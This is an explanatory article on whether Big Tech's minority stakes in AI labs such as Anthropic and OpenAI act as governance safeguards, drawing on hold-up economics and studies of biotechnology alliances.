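# Minority equity stakes as governance safeguards in Big Tech investments in AI labs

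## What a minority stake is, and who owns part of which AI lab

A minority stake is ownership of less than half of a company's shares, too little by itself to control the company. Some of the largest technology companies hold such stakes in the labs that build the most capable AI models. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, which makes Claude. All three investors also rent computing power to businesses, sell other companies' AI models alongside their own, and partner with the labs.

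Economists have long argued that a shareholding can steady a business relationship of this kind. A company that owns part of its partner loses money when the partner suffers, so it has a reason not to take advantage of it. Whether this applies to AI labs, and whether it benefits people outside the deal, depends largely on what the investors own. Anthropic's ownership became much clearer in November 2026, when the company first sold shares to the public and had to publish who held them.

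### Shares, votes and notes

A share is a unit of ownership in a company that normally carries two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights give the holder a claim on the company's profits and value, through any dividends and the share's sale price. Control rights, such as votes, board seats, vetoes and consultation rights, let the holder influence decisions. In a company with only one class of share, someone who owns a tenth of the shares has a claim on a tenth of the profits and casts a tenth of the votes.

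Companies can pull the two apart, and Anthropic has. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before it lists on a stock exchange, its Class A and Class N shares carry identical rights except on voting and conversion. A Class A share has one vote. A Class N share has none, except where the law requires one, and it generally turns into a Class A share when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. The holders of Class N stock are mainly strategic business partners. Such a partner can own a seventh of Anthropic, earn on each share exactly what a voting shareholder earns, and have no say at the shareholders' meeting. (The founders and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold most of the power to choose directors.)

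OpenAI has a different structure but a similar gap between ownership and control. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 percent of the business and Microsoft owns about 27 percent, but only the Foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*).

Both labs are public benefit corporations, which must by law balance their shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's directors have to weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the purpose in its charter, which is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty permits directors to give up revenue for safety but leaves them to decide how much and when.

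Some investors start with a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price agreed in advance. Until the exchange, the lender is a creditor and owns no part of the company. If the company does well, the lender can convert the note and take the gain. Amazon made much of its early investment in Anthropic this way. It bought notes in 2023 and 2024 that convert at fixed prices, roughly $2.09 a share for one year's notes and $5.05 for the other's, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public at $83. At the lower conversion price, $1 million of notes converts into roughly 478,000 shares, worth nearly $40 million at the offer price.

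### Three things a safeguard can protect

Opportunism means exploiting a partner's dependence or trust for one's own gain when the contract does not prevent it. Suppose a lab spends a year rewriting its software for the chips of one cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power from its data centres. The software now runs fast on those chips and badly on any others. When the contract comes up for renewal, the provider can ask for a higher price without breaking any promise, and the lab will pay it if that costs less than another year of rewriting. Economists call this form of opportunism a hold-up. A lab that expects a hold-up may never rewrite the software, leaving both companies without the faster system.

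A lab can also act opportunistically toward its cloud provider. It might use the provider's money and chips to build a large business, then steer its customers to a rival cloud.

Anthropic warns shareholders of risks of the first sort in its prospectus, the final sales document for the listing. The cloud providers may put their own computing needs and those of other customers ahead of Anthropic's, and may gain insight into its operations that helps their competing products. Lichtenberg (2026) reports this warning in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, which draws on the prospectus. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is evidence that the danger exists, but not that any provider has acted on it. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, similarly points out that the suppliers' contractual rights over financing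 and rent do not show that a supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

A safeguard against opportunism protects one partner from the other, but people also use the word "safeguard" in two other senses. An investor may want a safeguard that limits its loss if the lab fails. A convertible note does this to some extent, since a creditor normally has a claim ahead of the shareholders when a company collapses. The public, which is not a party to any of these contracts, may want a safeguard against unsafe AI, one that makes a lab less likely to release a dangerous model or reduces the harm if it does.

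These protections are easily conflated, but a stake can provide one without the others. Suppose a lab finds a serious flaw in a model a week before release. Its cloud provider owns 15 percent of the lab and has never overcharged it or withheld chips, so the stake has worked as a safeguard for the partner. The provider may still want the model released on time, because a delay costs the lab revenue and therefore costs its shareholders too. The provider's interests partly overlap with the public's, since an accident bad enough to ruin the lab would wipe out the shares. But harm to outsiders that the lab never pays for does not reduce the value of the stake.

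### How the investors came to own their shares

*Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes Microsoft's original arrangement with OpenAI as an exchange of computing power for a share of profits. Microsoft committed $13 billion in total. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and revised its owners' claims, which is known as a recapitalization. According to Microsoft's announcement, reproduced on the site invest24, Microsoft then held a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. Excluding OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5 percent.

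Dilution caused the drop. When a company issues shares to new investors, each existing holder owns a smaller fraction of it, though that fraction may be worth more. Microsoft benefited in this way, recording $5.9 billion of net gains on OpenAI in the nine months to 31 March 2026, mostly from dilution, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), a commentary on the company's quarterly filing. At the end of March Microsoft still held about 27 percent. By the end of June it had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion, according to its annual report.

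Amazon and Google took their stakes in Anthropic with less public disclosure. Amazon had still not disclosed its percentage in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) estimated it from public filings to be in the mid-to-high teens. Court documents had revealed Google's stake of roughly 14 percent. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June and filed publicly on 26 October.

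Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Alongside the public offering, it sold about 313 million Class N shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, at the same $83 a share, for about $26 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic did not break that sum down by buyer, but other reports say Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion, AMD paid $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. That leaves about $2.5 billion for Microsoft, Micron and TSMC together, which is a rough ceiling on Microsoft's purchase. Microsoft was already an investor by then, and had reported a gain of $3.2 billion on its Anthropic investment for April to June (Microsoft, 2026).

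Meanwhile Amazon had bought into OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. It paid $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $13.7 billion in the second and a final $21.3 billion in July, according to a Chinese-language summary of its quarterly report, 金融界's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* (2026). The $50 billion bought preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of common stock when a company pays dividends or winds up. It will convert to common stock if OpenAI goes public. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, which relies on the Financial Times, reports that the stake is about 5 percent of OpenAI and that OpenAI is valued at about $852 billion.

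Siegler thinks companies pay this much for part of a competitor as a hedge. If the investor's own AI work disappoints, it still owns some of whichever company wins. He also thinks investors avoid taking control only because it would raise red flags, which is a plausible guess about their motives. If he is right that the stakes are hedges, the investors did not buy them as a pledge of good behaviour toward the labs, though the stakes might still restrain the investors as a by-product.

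### The holdings in late 2026

The values below for Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares use the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026. All three investors build competing models, named in the first column.

| Investor (its own models) | Lab | Share of the lab | Money paid in | Latest value | Do the shares vote? | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (MAI) | OpenAI | 32.5% before recent funding rounds; about 27% in October 2025 and on 31 March 2026 | $11.9 billion by 30 June 2026 | About $135 billion in October 2025; roughly $230 billion if 27% still holds | Unclear; the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the board | invest24; om.co; Microsoft |
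| Amazon (Nova) | Anthropic | 14.6%, November 2026 | About $18 billion | About $172 billion | No | Lichtenberg; Zinner |
| Google (Gemini) | Anthropic | 13.4%, November 2026 | About $33 billion | About $157 billion | No | Lichtenberg; Zinner |
| Microsoft (MAI) | Anthropic | No percentage in Anthropic's announcement | At most about $2.5 billion in November 2026, on top of earlier purchases | No total given; $3.2 billion gain in April to June 2026 | Not those from November 2026 | Anthropic; Microsoft |
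| Amazon (Nova) | OpenAI | About 5%, July 2026 | $50 billion | About $43 billion at a round 5% | Unclear; preferred stock | 金融界; 张 |

The two Anthropic percentages come from the final prospectus and replace the 14.7 and 13.7 percent from an earlier filing, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported. They exclude the extra shares that the underwriters, the banks running the sale, had an option to buy. The banks bought all of them, which lowers each holding by about 0.15 of a percentage point. The $230 billion for Microsoft is 27 percent of $852 billion, and it is too high if later funding has diluted Microsoft again. The apparent loss on Amazon's OpenAI shares is probably due to rounding, since a 5.9 percent holding would be worth the full $50 billion.

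The percentages are also calculated differently. Microsoft's 27 percent of OpenAI is an "as-converted diluted" figure, which counts every convertible claim as if it had already become shares. Amazon's 14.6 percent of Anthropic counts only existing shares. Amazon still holds some of its convertible notes, and converting them all would raise its holding from 1.94 billion shares to about 3.48 billion, or 23.6 percent. At the offer price, the additional shares would be worth about $128 billion. The amount Amazon stands to lose if Anthropic does badly therefore depends on the notes as well as the 14.6 percent stake.

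Amazon and Microsoft account for their stakes differently, so changes in a lab's value affect their reported profits differently. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon recorded a $62.9 billion gain on its private holdings between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic shares, so a fall in Anthropic's price would be hard for Amazon's managers to ignore. Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake using a method that follows the lab's book value, not its market price. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft carried all its holdings under that method at $12.0 billion, a small fraction of what the OpenAI stake would sell for. Harming OpenAI would cause Microsoft an equally real economic loss, but much less of it would show up in quarterly profit.

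### Partners who are also rivals

Anthropic states in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." Many businesses buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud provider keeps a fee. These sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The three companies also compete with Anthropic through their own models. Google sells Gemini to many of the business customers that Anthropic wants, and Amazon has its Nova models. Microsoft introduced its first in-house models, including MAI-1 preview, in the autumn of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

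When a bank chooses Claude over Gemini, Google loses a sale as a model maker, gains a little as a shareholder, and may collect a fee if the bank buys through Google's cloud. The size of Google's stake alone is not enough to determine which of these matters most to the company.

None of the main holdings is a cross-holding, in which two companies own shares in each other. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, but OpenAI owns no comparable part of Microsoft, and Anthropic owns no comparable part of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If Google imposes harsh terms on Anthropic, Google's own shares in the lab lose value. Anthropic has no shareholding that would make it share Google's losses if it broke its commitments to Google, so it needs other reasons to keep them, such as its need for chips, money and customers.

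## How owning part of a partner weakens the incentive to exploit it

Cloud providers and labs sign long contracts, but no contract covers every way one company can take advantage of another. Courts are slow, and judges may know too little about the technology to tell good service from the bare minimum the wording allows. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that business partners who cannot rely on a court often use the commercial equivalent of a hostage, something of value that a party will lose if it breaks faith. Companies put money or equipment at risk, much as rulers once handed over relatives to guarantee a treaty.

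### What makes a good hostage

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, takes an example from the economist Benjamin Klein. A chain may require its franchisees to rent the land under their outlets from the chain on short leases. A franchisee that lets quality slip can lose its lease, and with it whatever it has spent on the outlet and cannot recover, so this spending serves as the hostage.

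Williamson's model shows why a company might voluntarily offer a safeguard. In an example with illustrative dollar figures, a buyer orders a component, and the supplier spends $10 on equipment that has no other use. The buyer then learns what the component is worth to it, which is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100, and confirms or cancels the order. If the order goes ahead, making the component costs another $20. If cancelling is free, the supplier has to recover its $10 from the orders that go ahead, and it breaks even at a price of about $35.50. The buyer therefore cancels whenever the component is worth less than that, even though production would be worthwhile at any value above $20.

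Now suppose the buyer posts a $10 hostage, which goes to the supplier if the buyer cancels. The supplier can then break even at a price of $30. Cancelling costs the buyer $10, so it prefers to pay $30 for any component worth more than $20 to it, which is exactly when the component is worth making. The buyer's average gain rises from about $20.80 to $22 an order. The supplier breaks even either way, so the buyer gets the whole benefit of posting the hostage.

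A hostage secures a promise only if the giver would mind losing it, and the receiver can misjudge that. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England accepted John Marshall's second son as a guarantee that John would keep an agreement. John used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons, and Stephen could not bring himself to kill him. Friedman thinks Stephen had overestimated what the boy was worth to his father. Stephen's mercy also shows that a threat to destroy a hostage works only if the holder would carry it out.

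A hostage that the receiver wants for itself creates the opposite danger, because the supplier might provoke a cancellation to keep the $10, perhaps by withholding information the buyer needs. It might also claim to have bought the equipment, but spend less and collect the bond on a technicality. Williamson thinks the danger is especially great when the supplier keeps the specialised equipment and could use it to enter the buyer's market. A cloud provider that also builds AI models would be in roughly that position if a lab gave it such a bond.

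Economists call one remedy the "ugly princess". A king who loves two daughters equally should give the less attractive one as a hostage, because losing her would hurt him just as much and his enemy would be less tempted to keep her. Parisi (2017) defines a hostage as something that has value for the giver and little or none for the receiver, whereas both sides generally value collateral equally. Williamson recommends such a hostage for screening out unreliable partners, but it doesn't compensate the receiver after a breach. If the supplier in the example got nothing from the buyer's lost $10, its break-even price would rise back from $30 to about $33.

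Partners can avoid the risk of seizure if each keeps its own hostage. Suppose two companies each build equipment to supply the other, and both understand that if one stops buying, the other will too. The first company then has to pay $2 for a delivery that is worth $1.90 to it and costs $1 to make. If only this purchase mattered, it would refuse, and the two companies together would forgo a gain of 90 cents. But refusing would also end its own sales to the partner, on which it earns $1, so it accepts the ten-cent loss. Williamson notes that the companies never exchange the equipment that serves as a hostage, so neither can seize the other's.

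### How a shareholding differs from a hostage

A shareholding resembles that last arrangement, since the investor keeps the shares. When a cloud provider harms a lab that it partly owns, its stake in the lab loses value in proportion to the damage. This happens without the lab seizing a bond or a court deciding whether a breach took place.

An equity stake imposes only a small penalty on a provider that exploits a lab. Suppose the provider can extract an extra $1 billion from the lab. If it would forfeit a $2 billion bond by doing so, it will leave the lab alone. If it owns 15 percent of the lab instead, its shares lose about $150 million in value and it comes out $850 million ahead.

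A stake aligns incentives by giving the holder a fraction of the partner's gains and the same fraction of its losses. This can encourage help that no contract could specify, such as lending the lab good engineers during an outage, because the investor receives part of the benefit. But an investor that owns less than the whole lab still gains by moving a dollar from the lab's account to its own. The stake therefore doesn't remove the investor's wish for a higher price, so if it reduces hold-ups, it must do so in some other way.

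### The price of cooperation in Van den Steen's model

The economist Eric Van den Steen modeled such a mechanism in 2000. Firm A, which could be a lab, makes an investment that pays off only if firm B cooperates. Once A has spent the money, B can demand a price, *p*, for its cooperation. If they agree, A receives the surplus from cooperation, *S*, and pays *p* out of it. If they do not agree, neither gets anything. B owns a fraction *h* of A's shares and has no say in A's decisions.

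Each firm's managers maximise the value of their own firm, counting any shares that it holds in the other. B therefore gains the price plus its fraction of what A has left:

B's gain = *p* + *h*(*S* − *p*)

A's gain = *S* − *p*

Neither line includes A's investment, because A has already spent the money and cannot recover it by refusing a deal, which exposes A to a hold-up.

The model predicts the price with Nash bargaining, a standard rule under which two equally strong parties settle where the product of their gains is largest. Each extra dollar of price costs A a full dollar but gives B only 1 − *h*, because B loses *h* through its shares. The product of the gains peaks where

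(1 − *h*)(*S* − *p*) = *p* + *h*(*S* − *p*)

and solving this for the price gives

*p* = *S*(1 − 2*h*) / (2(1 − *h*)).

With no stake in A, B takes half the surplus. The price falls as B's stake grows and reaches zero when B owns half of A. The table applies the formula to a surplus of $100.

| B's stake in A | Price B receives | What A keeps | B's part of what A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | $50.00 | $0 |
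| 13.7% | $42.10 | $57.90 | $7.90 |
| 14.7% | $41.40 | $58.60 | $8.60 |
| 27% | $31.50 | $68.50 | $18.50 |
| 50% | $0 | $100.00 | $50.00 |

The middle three stakes are Google's and Amazon's in Anthropic, as EconoTimes reported them before the listing, and Microsoft's in OpenAI. Anthropic's final figures change the prices by about 20 cents at most. These rows only illustrate the formula and are not estimates of what the companies charge the labs, because real negotiations cover many things the model leaves out.

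In every row, the price and B's share of what A keeps add up to $50, so B's total from the bargain is the same whatever its stake. The total for A's other shareholders is also the same. The stake changes only who pays for the investment. As a shareholder, B bears a fraction *h* of A's original spending, whereas without a stake it would bear none.

If a project costs A $60 and creates a surplus of $100, A expects to keep only $50 without a stake, so it never starts the project and $40 of value is lost. With a 14.7 percent stake, A would keep $58.60, which is still less than the cost. With a 27 percent stake, A keeps $68.50 and goes ahead. A undertakes every project that is worth more than it costs only when its stake reaches 50 percent, so in this model a minority stake can reduce underinvestment but not eliminate it. The surplus does not account for any harm to outsiders.

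The result also depends heavily on the assumption of equal bargaining power. If *b* is B's share of that power, the same calculation gives *p* = *S*(*b* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). When B has 80 percent of the power, a 14.7 percent stake lowers the price only from $80 to about $76.60. If B can make one final demand that A must accept or refuse, B takes the whole $100 at any stake below full ownership. A stake therefore protects a lab least when the lab has little bargaining power, which is when it most needs protection.

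### Who has to hold the shares

Suppose that A, the dependent firm, buys 20 percent of B instead. For every dollar A pays B, 20 cents comes back to A through its shares. The two firms take this into account when they bargain, and the price rises from $50 to $62.50. A recovers $12.50 and ends up with $50, the same as without the shares, so it has no more reason to invest than before.

Van den Steen concludes that the party able to exploit the other has to hold the stake. Amazon's shares in Anthropic might therefore restrain Amazon when Anthropic depends on its chips. They do not protect Amazon if it builds data centres for Anthropic and Anthropic then demands better terms, because the shareholder, Amazon, is then the dependent party.

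When two firms depend on each other, the efficient cross-holding in Van den Steen's analysis amounts to a merger. Once A owns part of B, A's spending hurts A both directly and by lowering the value of B, which owns part of A. B then needs more than half of A to restore A's willingness to invest. If A owns 50 percent of B, B needs about 67 percent of A. To protect B's own investments, A then needs 75 percent of B, which raises the stake B needs to 80 percent. These increases stop only when each firm owns all of the other.

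### Whose gains the managers count

*The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) presents an earlier model of how the ownership of inventions affects research. A research unit supplies effort, and a customer supplies money and wants to use the invention. Nobody can describe an invention before it exists, so the contract can settle only who will own it. If the research unit owns it, the two bargain over a licence fee afterwards. The result is less hopeful here. According to Van den Steen, giving the customer shares in the research unit does not cure underinvestment in this setting.

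The two models differ in whose gains the decision-maker considers. In Van den Steen's model, managers maximise the value of all of A's shares, including B's, and every shareholder bears part of the investment's cost. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the research unit cares about its own return, and a shareholder cannot take over part of a researcher's effort.

In every row of the earlier table, A's other shareholders get $50. At a 27 percent stake, for example, they own 73 percent of $68.50, which is $50. A researcher who owned all those shares and personally bore $60 worth of effort would lose $10 whatever the size of the customer's stake, and so would never begin.

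*The management of innovation* (Kusterer and Schmitz, 2017) tested Aghion and Tirole's theory in a laboratory experiment with 576 participants. As the theory predicts, ownership affected both how much people invested and how they divided the revenue. This supports the general idea that people consider the later bargain when they invest. But the experiment varied who owned the innovation, so it does not show whether a partial shareholding helps.

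For AI labs, Van den Steen's assumption about costs seems more realistic. A lab's largest investments are in chips, electricity and salaries. The company pays for these, so all its shareholders bear the cost. His assumption about managers is more doubtful. EconoTimes reported that a company owned by Anthropic's founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes after the listing, and the directors must also weigh a public purpose against financial returns. If they give little weight to the value of Amazon's shares, Amazon's stake will do less to encourage investment.

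A stake weakens the incentive to exploit a partner only if the investor's managers take its value into account. An executive whose bonus depends on cloud revenue may press for a high price even if the parent company loses part of the gain on its shares in the partner. Microsoft's accounting makes this more likely, because changes in OpenAI's market value mostly don't affect Microsoft's reported quarterly profit.

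If B had control rights, such as voting shares or seats on A's board, it could push A to accept a high price. A larger stake would then make a hold-up easier as well as less rewarding. Anthropic's Class N stock fits the model well because it is non-voting. A 50 percent stake, which gives the best result in the model, would usually bring the investor close to control.

### An investor with a larger business

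In Van den Steen's model, B's only interests are the price and its shares in A. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have far larger businesses that can profit at a lab's expense.

Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, according to Fortune, an average of at least $10 billion a year. If Amazon raised its charges by 5 percent, it would collect an extra $500 million a year and bear about $73 million of that cost through its 14.6 percent stake, leaving it roughly $427 million a year better off. Anthropic's contract may rule out such an increase, but in that case the protection comes from the contract rather than from Amazon's stake.

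An equity stake deters exploitation more when the exploitation destroys value instead of just moving it from the lab to the investor. An investor that owns a share *h* of the lab loses overall only if the lab loses more than 1/*h* dollars for each dollar the investor gains. For Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI, this threshold is about $3.70. For Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, it is about $6.80 and $7.50 respectively. If Amazon converted all its remaining notes and held 23.6 percent, its threshold would fall to about $4.20.

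Suppose that Amazon earned $1 billion by diverting chips from Anthropic to its own Nova models. If Anthropic had to turn customers away and lost $5 billion in value, Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose $730 million, and the diversion would still be profitable. If Anthropic lost $8 billion, the stake would lose about $1.17 billion, and the diversion would be unprofitable. Amazon would also lose fees from reselling Claude, which gives it another reason for restraint. Stakes of this size are therefore a better safeguard against a provider that severely damages a lab than against one that quietly overcharges it.

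Amazon's stake in Anthropic should deter it from raising the prices it charges the lab only to the extent that an increase would reduce the stake's value. Fortune reports that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, $12.3 billion of it from an upward revaluation. That is far more than the $427 million a year from a small price increase, but Amazon would keep almost all of the gain if the increase barely changed Anthropic's value. The loss in value could be large if investors took the increase as a sign of worse to come.

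Economists noticed this conflict long before the AI deals, in work on corporate venture capital, which is investment by established companies in start-ups. Fulghieri and Sevilir (2009) describe a 2002 model by Hellmann in which a start-up gains from working with a strategic investor but faces a conflict of interest with that investor. In their own model, companies fund outside research to get ahead of their rivals, and doing so is most valuable where competition is intense. An investor with that motive wants the start-up's work to strengthen the investor's main business, which may not be what makes the start-up most valuable.

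People who negotiate alliances seem to worry more about their main businesses than about hold-ups. For *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) interviewed practitioners, including executives at the drug company Merck. Hold-ups played a much smaller part in these conversations than spillovers, the effects of a joint project on each partner's other profits.

Baker and colleagues then built a model in which two partners each own an asset that is useful only together with the other's. A contract can secure minimal performance, but each owner decides how its asset is actually used. Suppose a joint project earns each partner $1 million, but also adds $5 million to the first partner's other profits and takes $3 million from the second's. Together they would gain $4 million, but the second partner would lose $2 million, so it would refuse to cooperate fully.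 Even if it owned both assets and received all $2 million of the project's profits, it would still lose $1 million.

Google could be in the second partner's position. If lost Gemini sales cost it more than it gains from Claude as a shareholder and reseller, it has a reason to deliver the computing power its contract requires but keep its best chips and engineers for its own models.

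## What biotechnology alliances show about equity as a safeguard

Drug companies and the small biotechnology firms whose research they fund have faced this kind of temptation for decades. The drug company has money, factories and a sales force, while the small firm has scientists who might discover something valuable that no contract can specify in advance. Drug companies often buy a minority stake in the firm as part of the deal. Researchers have examined hundreds of these stakes, which are the closest well-studied parallel to Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic.

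In a typical alliance, the biotechnology firm looks for drug targets, molecules in the body that trigger or block a disease. It passes the promising ones to the drug company, which runs the clinical trials, then makes and sells the drug. The biotechnology firm's scientists may move to other projects, and the drug company may neglect the new drug in favour of its own. Robinson and Stuart (2002), in *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances*, found that many contracts require the drug company to develop the alliance's drugs as vigorously as its own. People in the industry told them that no explicit mechanism existed for monitoring such promises.

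In *Using Equity Participation to Support Exchange* (1989), Gary Pisano offered an early explanation of why partners add shares to a contract. According to *Safeguarding from the Sharks*, a later study of drug company stakes, Pisano argued that shares align the partners' incentives and that a board seat lets the investor monitor the work. If he is right, equity should be most common where a contract alone leaves the most room for opportunism.

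### Inside the contracts

Robinson and Stuart analysed 126 contracts from 1990 to 1998, all for early-stage research in genomics, the use of genetics to understand disease. They began with 218 deals and removed 66 that were mainly licences for existing products and 26 that covered later-stage work. They relied on summaries that a data company compiled from public filings and news reports, so they could not see confidential terms such as royalty rates.

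In all 126 deals, the sponsor paid in stages as the research progressed. In 81 or 82 of the deals (the paper gives both counts), the sponsor also bought shares in the biotechnology firm, spending $7.4 million on average for about 11 percent of the firm's value.

The type of share depended on whether the firm was publicly traded. Of the 54 equity deals with private firms, 40 used preferred shares, and the sponsor could convert at least 30 of those holdings into common stock. Conversion usually happened when the firm went public. Fifteen deals linked the sponsor's stake to that listing, for example by requiring it to buy more shares on the day. Only nine gave the sponsor a board seat, and none gave it a majority. Among the 28 equity deals with listed firms, 26 used common stock and two gave the sponsor a board seat.

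Bristol Myers Squibb invested in Cadus in stages. The drug company bought $12.5 million of convertible preferred shares at $3.50 each in July 1994, and another $5 million at $4 in September 1995, after Cadus reached a research milestone. When Cadus went public in July 1996, Bristol Myers Squibb converted its preferred shares and bought $2.5 million of common stock at $7. It had committed most of its money at the start, but the rest depended on Cadus making progress.

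Bayer's 1998 deal with Millennium Pharmaceuticals was much larger, with just over $96 million of equity. Bayer paid at least 15 percent more than the market price and could send someone to Millennium's board meetings twice a year. It could not increase its stake for three years, which protected Millennium from a gradual takeover. It also could not sell more than 2.5 million shares in any one year unless Millennium agreed to a merger. This limit on sales made the equity a better safeguard, because Bayer could not quickly sell all its shares and then mistreat Millennium. It would still have owned shares when the damage became known.

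Much of the protection came from the contracts rather than the shares. Committees with equal numbers of members from each company usually ran the projects. They needed a majority or unanimity to act, so either company could block a decision. In 51 contracts, the sponsor alone could end the agreement for any reason after a set date. The small firm often had some protection in that case too, since under 75 contracts it got back the rights to its discoveries.

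### Hostage, information, option or cash

A drug company can have several reasons to buy shares in a research firm, and only some of them concern good behaviour. If the shares serve as a hostage for good behaviour, partners should use them most where contracts are hardest to write. Robinson and Stuart tested this by measuring the length of each contract summary, assuming that vaguer projects take more words to specify. The average summary was about 20 kilobytes long, and each additional $1 million of equity was associated with roughly 0.4 to 0.7 kilobytes more.

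This is weak support for the hostage explanation. Whether a deal included any equity did not predict the length of its summary. Larger stakes also tended to accompany larger projects, and the regressions do not control for project size, so the summaries may be longer because there was more to describe. *Safeguarding from the Sharks* and other later work treat equity as a response to hazard, but Robinson and Stuart warn that their correlations do not establish causes.

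Better evidence comes from *Corporate Equity Ownership and Product-Market Relationships* (1998), which covers trading partners in general. Stakes were larger in companies with more specialised assets, which are presumably easier for a partner to exploit. This relationship was stronger among companies that could fund their later investments themselves, which suggests that they were not just selling shares to raise cash.

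Investors may also buy shares to learn about a firm and its project. A drug company often can't tell how good a research firm is. In Filson and Morales's model (*Equity Links and Information Acquisition in Biotechnology Alliances*, 2001; journal version 2006), a stake helps the sponsor judge both the firm's ability and the project's quality. The use of equity should then depend on the type of project and the firm's earlier alliances, since these affect how much the sponsor still has to learn. Filson and Morales found support for this in a large set of biotechnology alliances.

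Robinson and Stuart's data fit this too, because equity was more common in deals with younger firms, which sponsors know less about. But young firms are also likely to be short of money, so their need for financing would explain the pattern equally well.

A stake can also work as an option, letting the holder invest more later without committing to it now. Suppose a biotechnology firm costs $100 million and has a one in four chance of being worth $300 million, but will otherwise be worth nothing. A drug company that buys it outright loses $25 million on average. If the company instead pays $10 million for a tenth of the firm and secures the right to buy the rest for $90 million once the results are in, it has a three in four chance of losing $10 million and a one in four chance of gaining $200 million, for an average gain of $42.5 million.

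Nearly all of that gain comes from the agreed price. Without it, the other owners of a successful firm would ask $270 million for the remaining nine-tenths, and the drug company would lose $2.5 million on average. A plain shareholding therefore has little value as an option unless it comes with a right to buy more or lets the investor see the results before others do.

Folta (1998) tested the option explanation on 402 biotechnology transactions and found strong support for it. He treated both minority stakes and joint ventures as ways to delay deciding whether to buy the other firm or develop the technology in-house. He suggests that when a technology's value is very uncertain, the cost of committing to it can outweigh the administrative advantages of owning the whole firm.

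Some of the contracts fit Folta's account badly. Bayer could hardly have used its Millennium shares as a step toward a takeover while its contract stopped it from buying more. *Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships* (Allen and Phillips, 2000) covers 402 corporate shareholdings in many industries, a different set from Folta's 402. Other companies had bought 84 of the firms in that sample by the end of 1996, but the original investor was the buyer in only 11 of those cases. This suggests that most of these investors either had no plan to take over or changed their minds. It doesn't refute the option explanation, because the count leaves out takeovers in the first two years and investors often let options lapse.

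The option and hostage explanations have opposite implications for an AI lab. Equity works as a hostage only if the investor would lose a lot by walking away, but an option is valuable because the investor can walk away with little loss. If Amazon or Google bought Anthropic shares mainly to keep its choices open, it would want to be able to sell them as freely as possible, and that freedom would weaken the shares as a safeguard.

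Finally, the small firm may just need money. In Robinson and Stuart's data, upfront cash payments were about $2.4 million smaller when the sponsor also bought shares, after allowing for differences such as the project's stage and the firm's age. Robinson and Stuart suggest that a share purchase can be a disguised upfront payment, and many executives who negotiate these deals describe it the same way. *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* examined 200 biotechnology agreements from 1980 to 1995 and found that the availability of outside finance affected how well the agreements performed. It draws on Aghion and Tirole's theory, which implies that when investors are scarce, a small firm may have to give up control rights even if it would be more efficient for the firm to keep them.

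These motives can coexist in one deal. In *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships*, Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006) examined more than 10,000 customer-supplier relationships and found that gaps in contracts and difficulty raising finance both helped explain when the customer bought a stake.

### Why biotechnology firms kept investors off their boards

An investor may learn enough about its partner through an equity stake to compete with it. *Safeguarding from the Sharks* tests how much this risk worries biotechnology firms, using data on 337 minority stakes that drug companies took between 1990 and 2006. The average stake was about 8 percent, and the investor received a board seat in only 14 percent of the deals.

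The researchers used patents to measure how far the two companies' technologies overlapped. They also counted the research alliances the investor had formed in the same area of medicine over the previous five years, since those partners might compete with the biotechnology firm. A one-standard-deviation increase in overlap, a fairly typical difference between deals, lowered the chance of a board seat by 5.2 percentage points, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of these alliances lowered it by 5.3 points. Both effects are large relative to the average chance of 14 percent.

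These biotechnology firms seem to have been most cautious with the investors best placed to exploit them, which suggests that a shareholding alone does not make an investor trustworthy. If owning 8 percent of a firm stopped a drug company from misusing the firm's secrets, the firm would have little reason to keep that company out of its boardroom.

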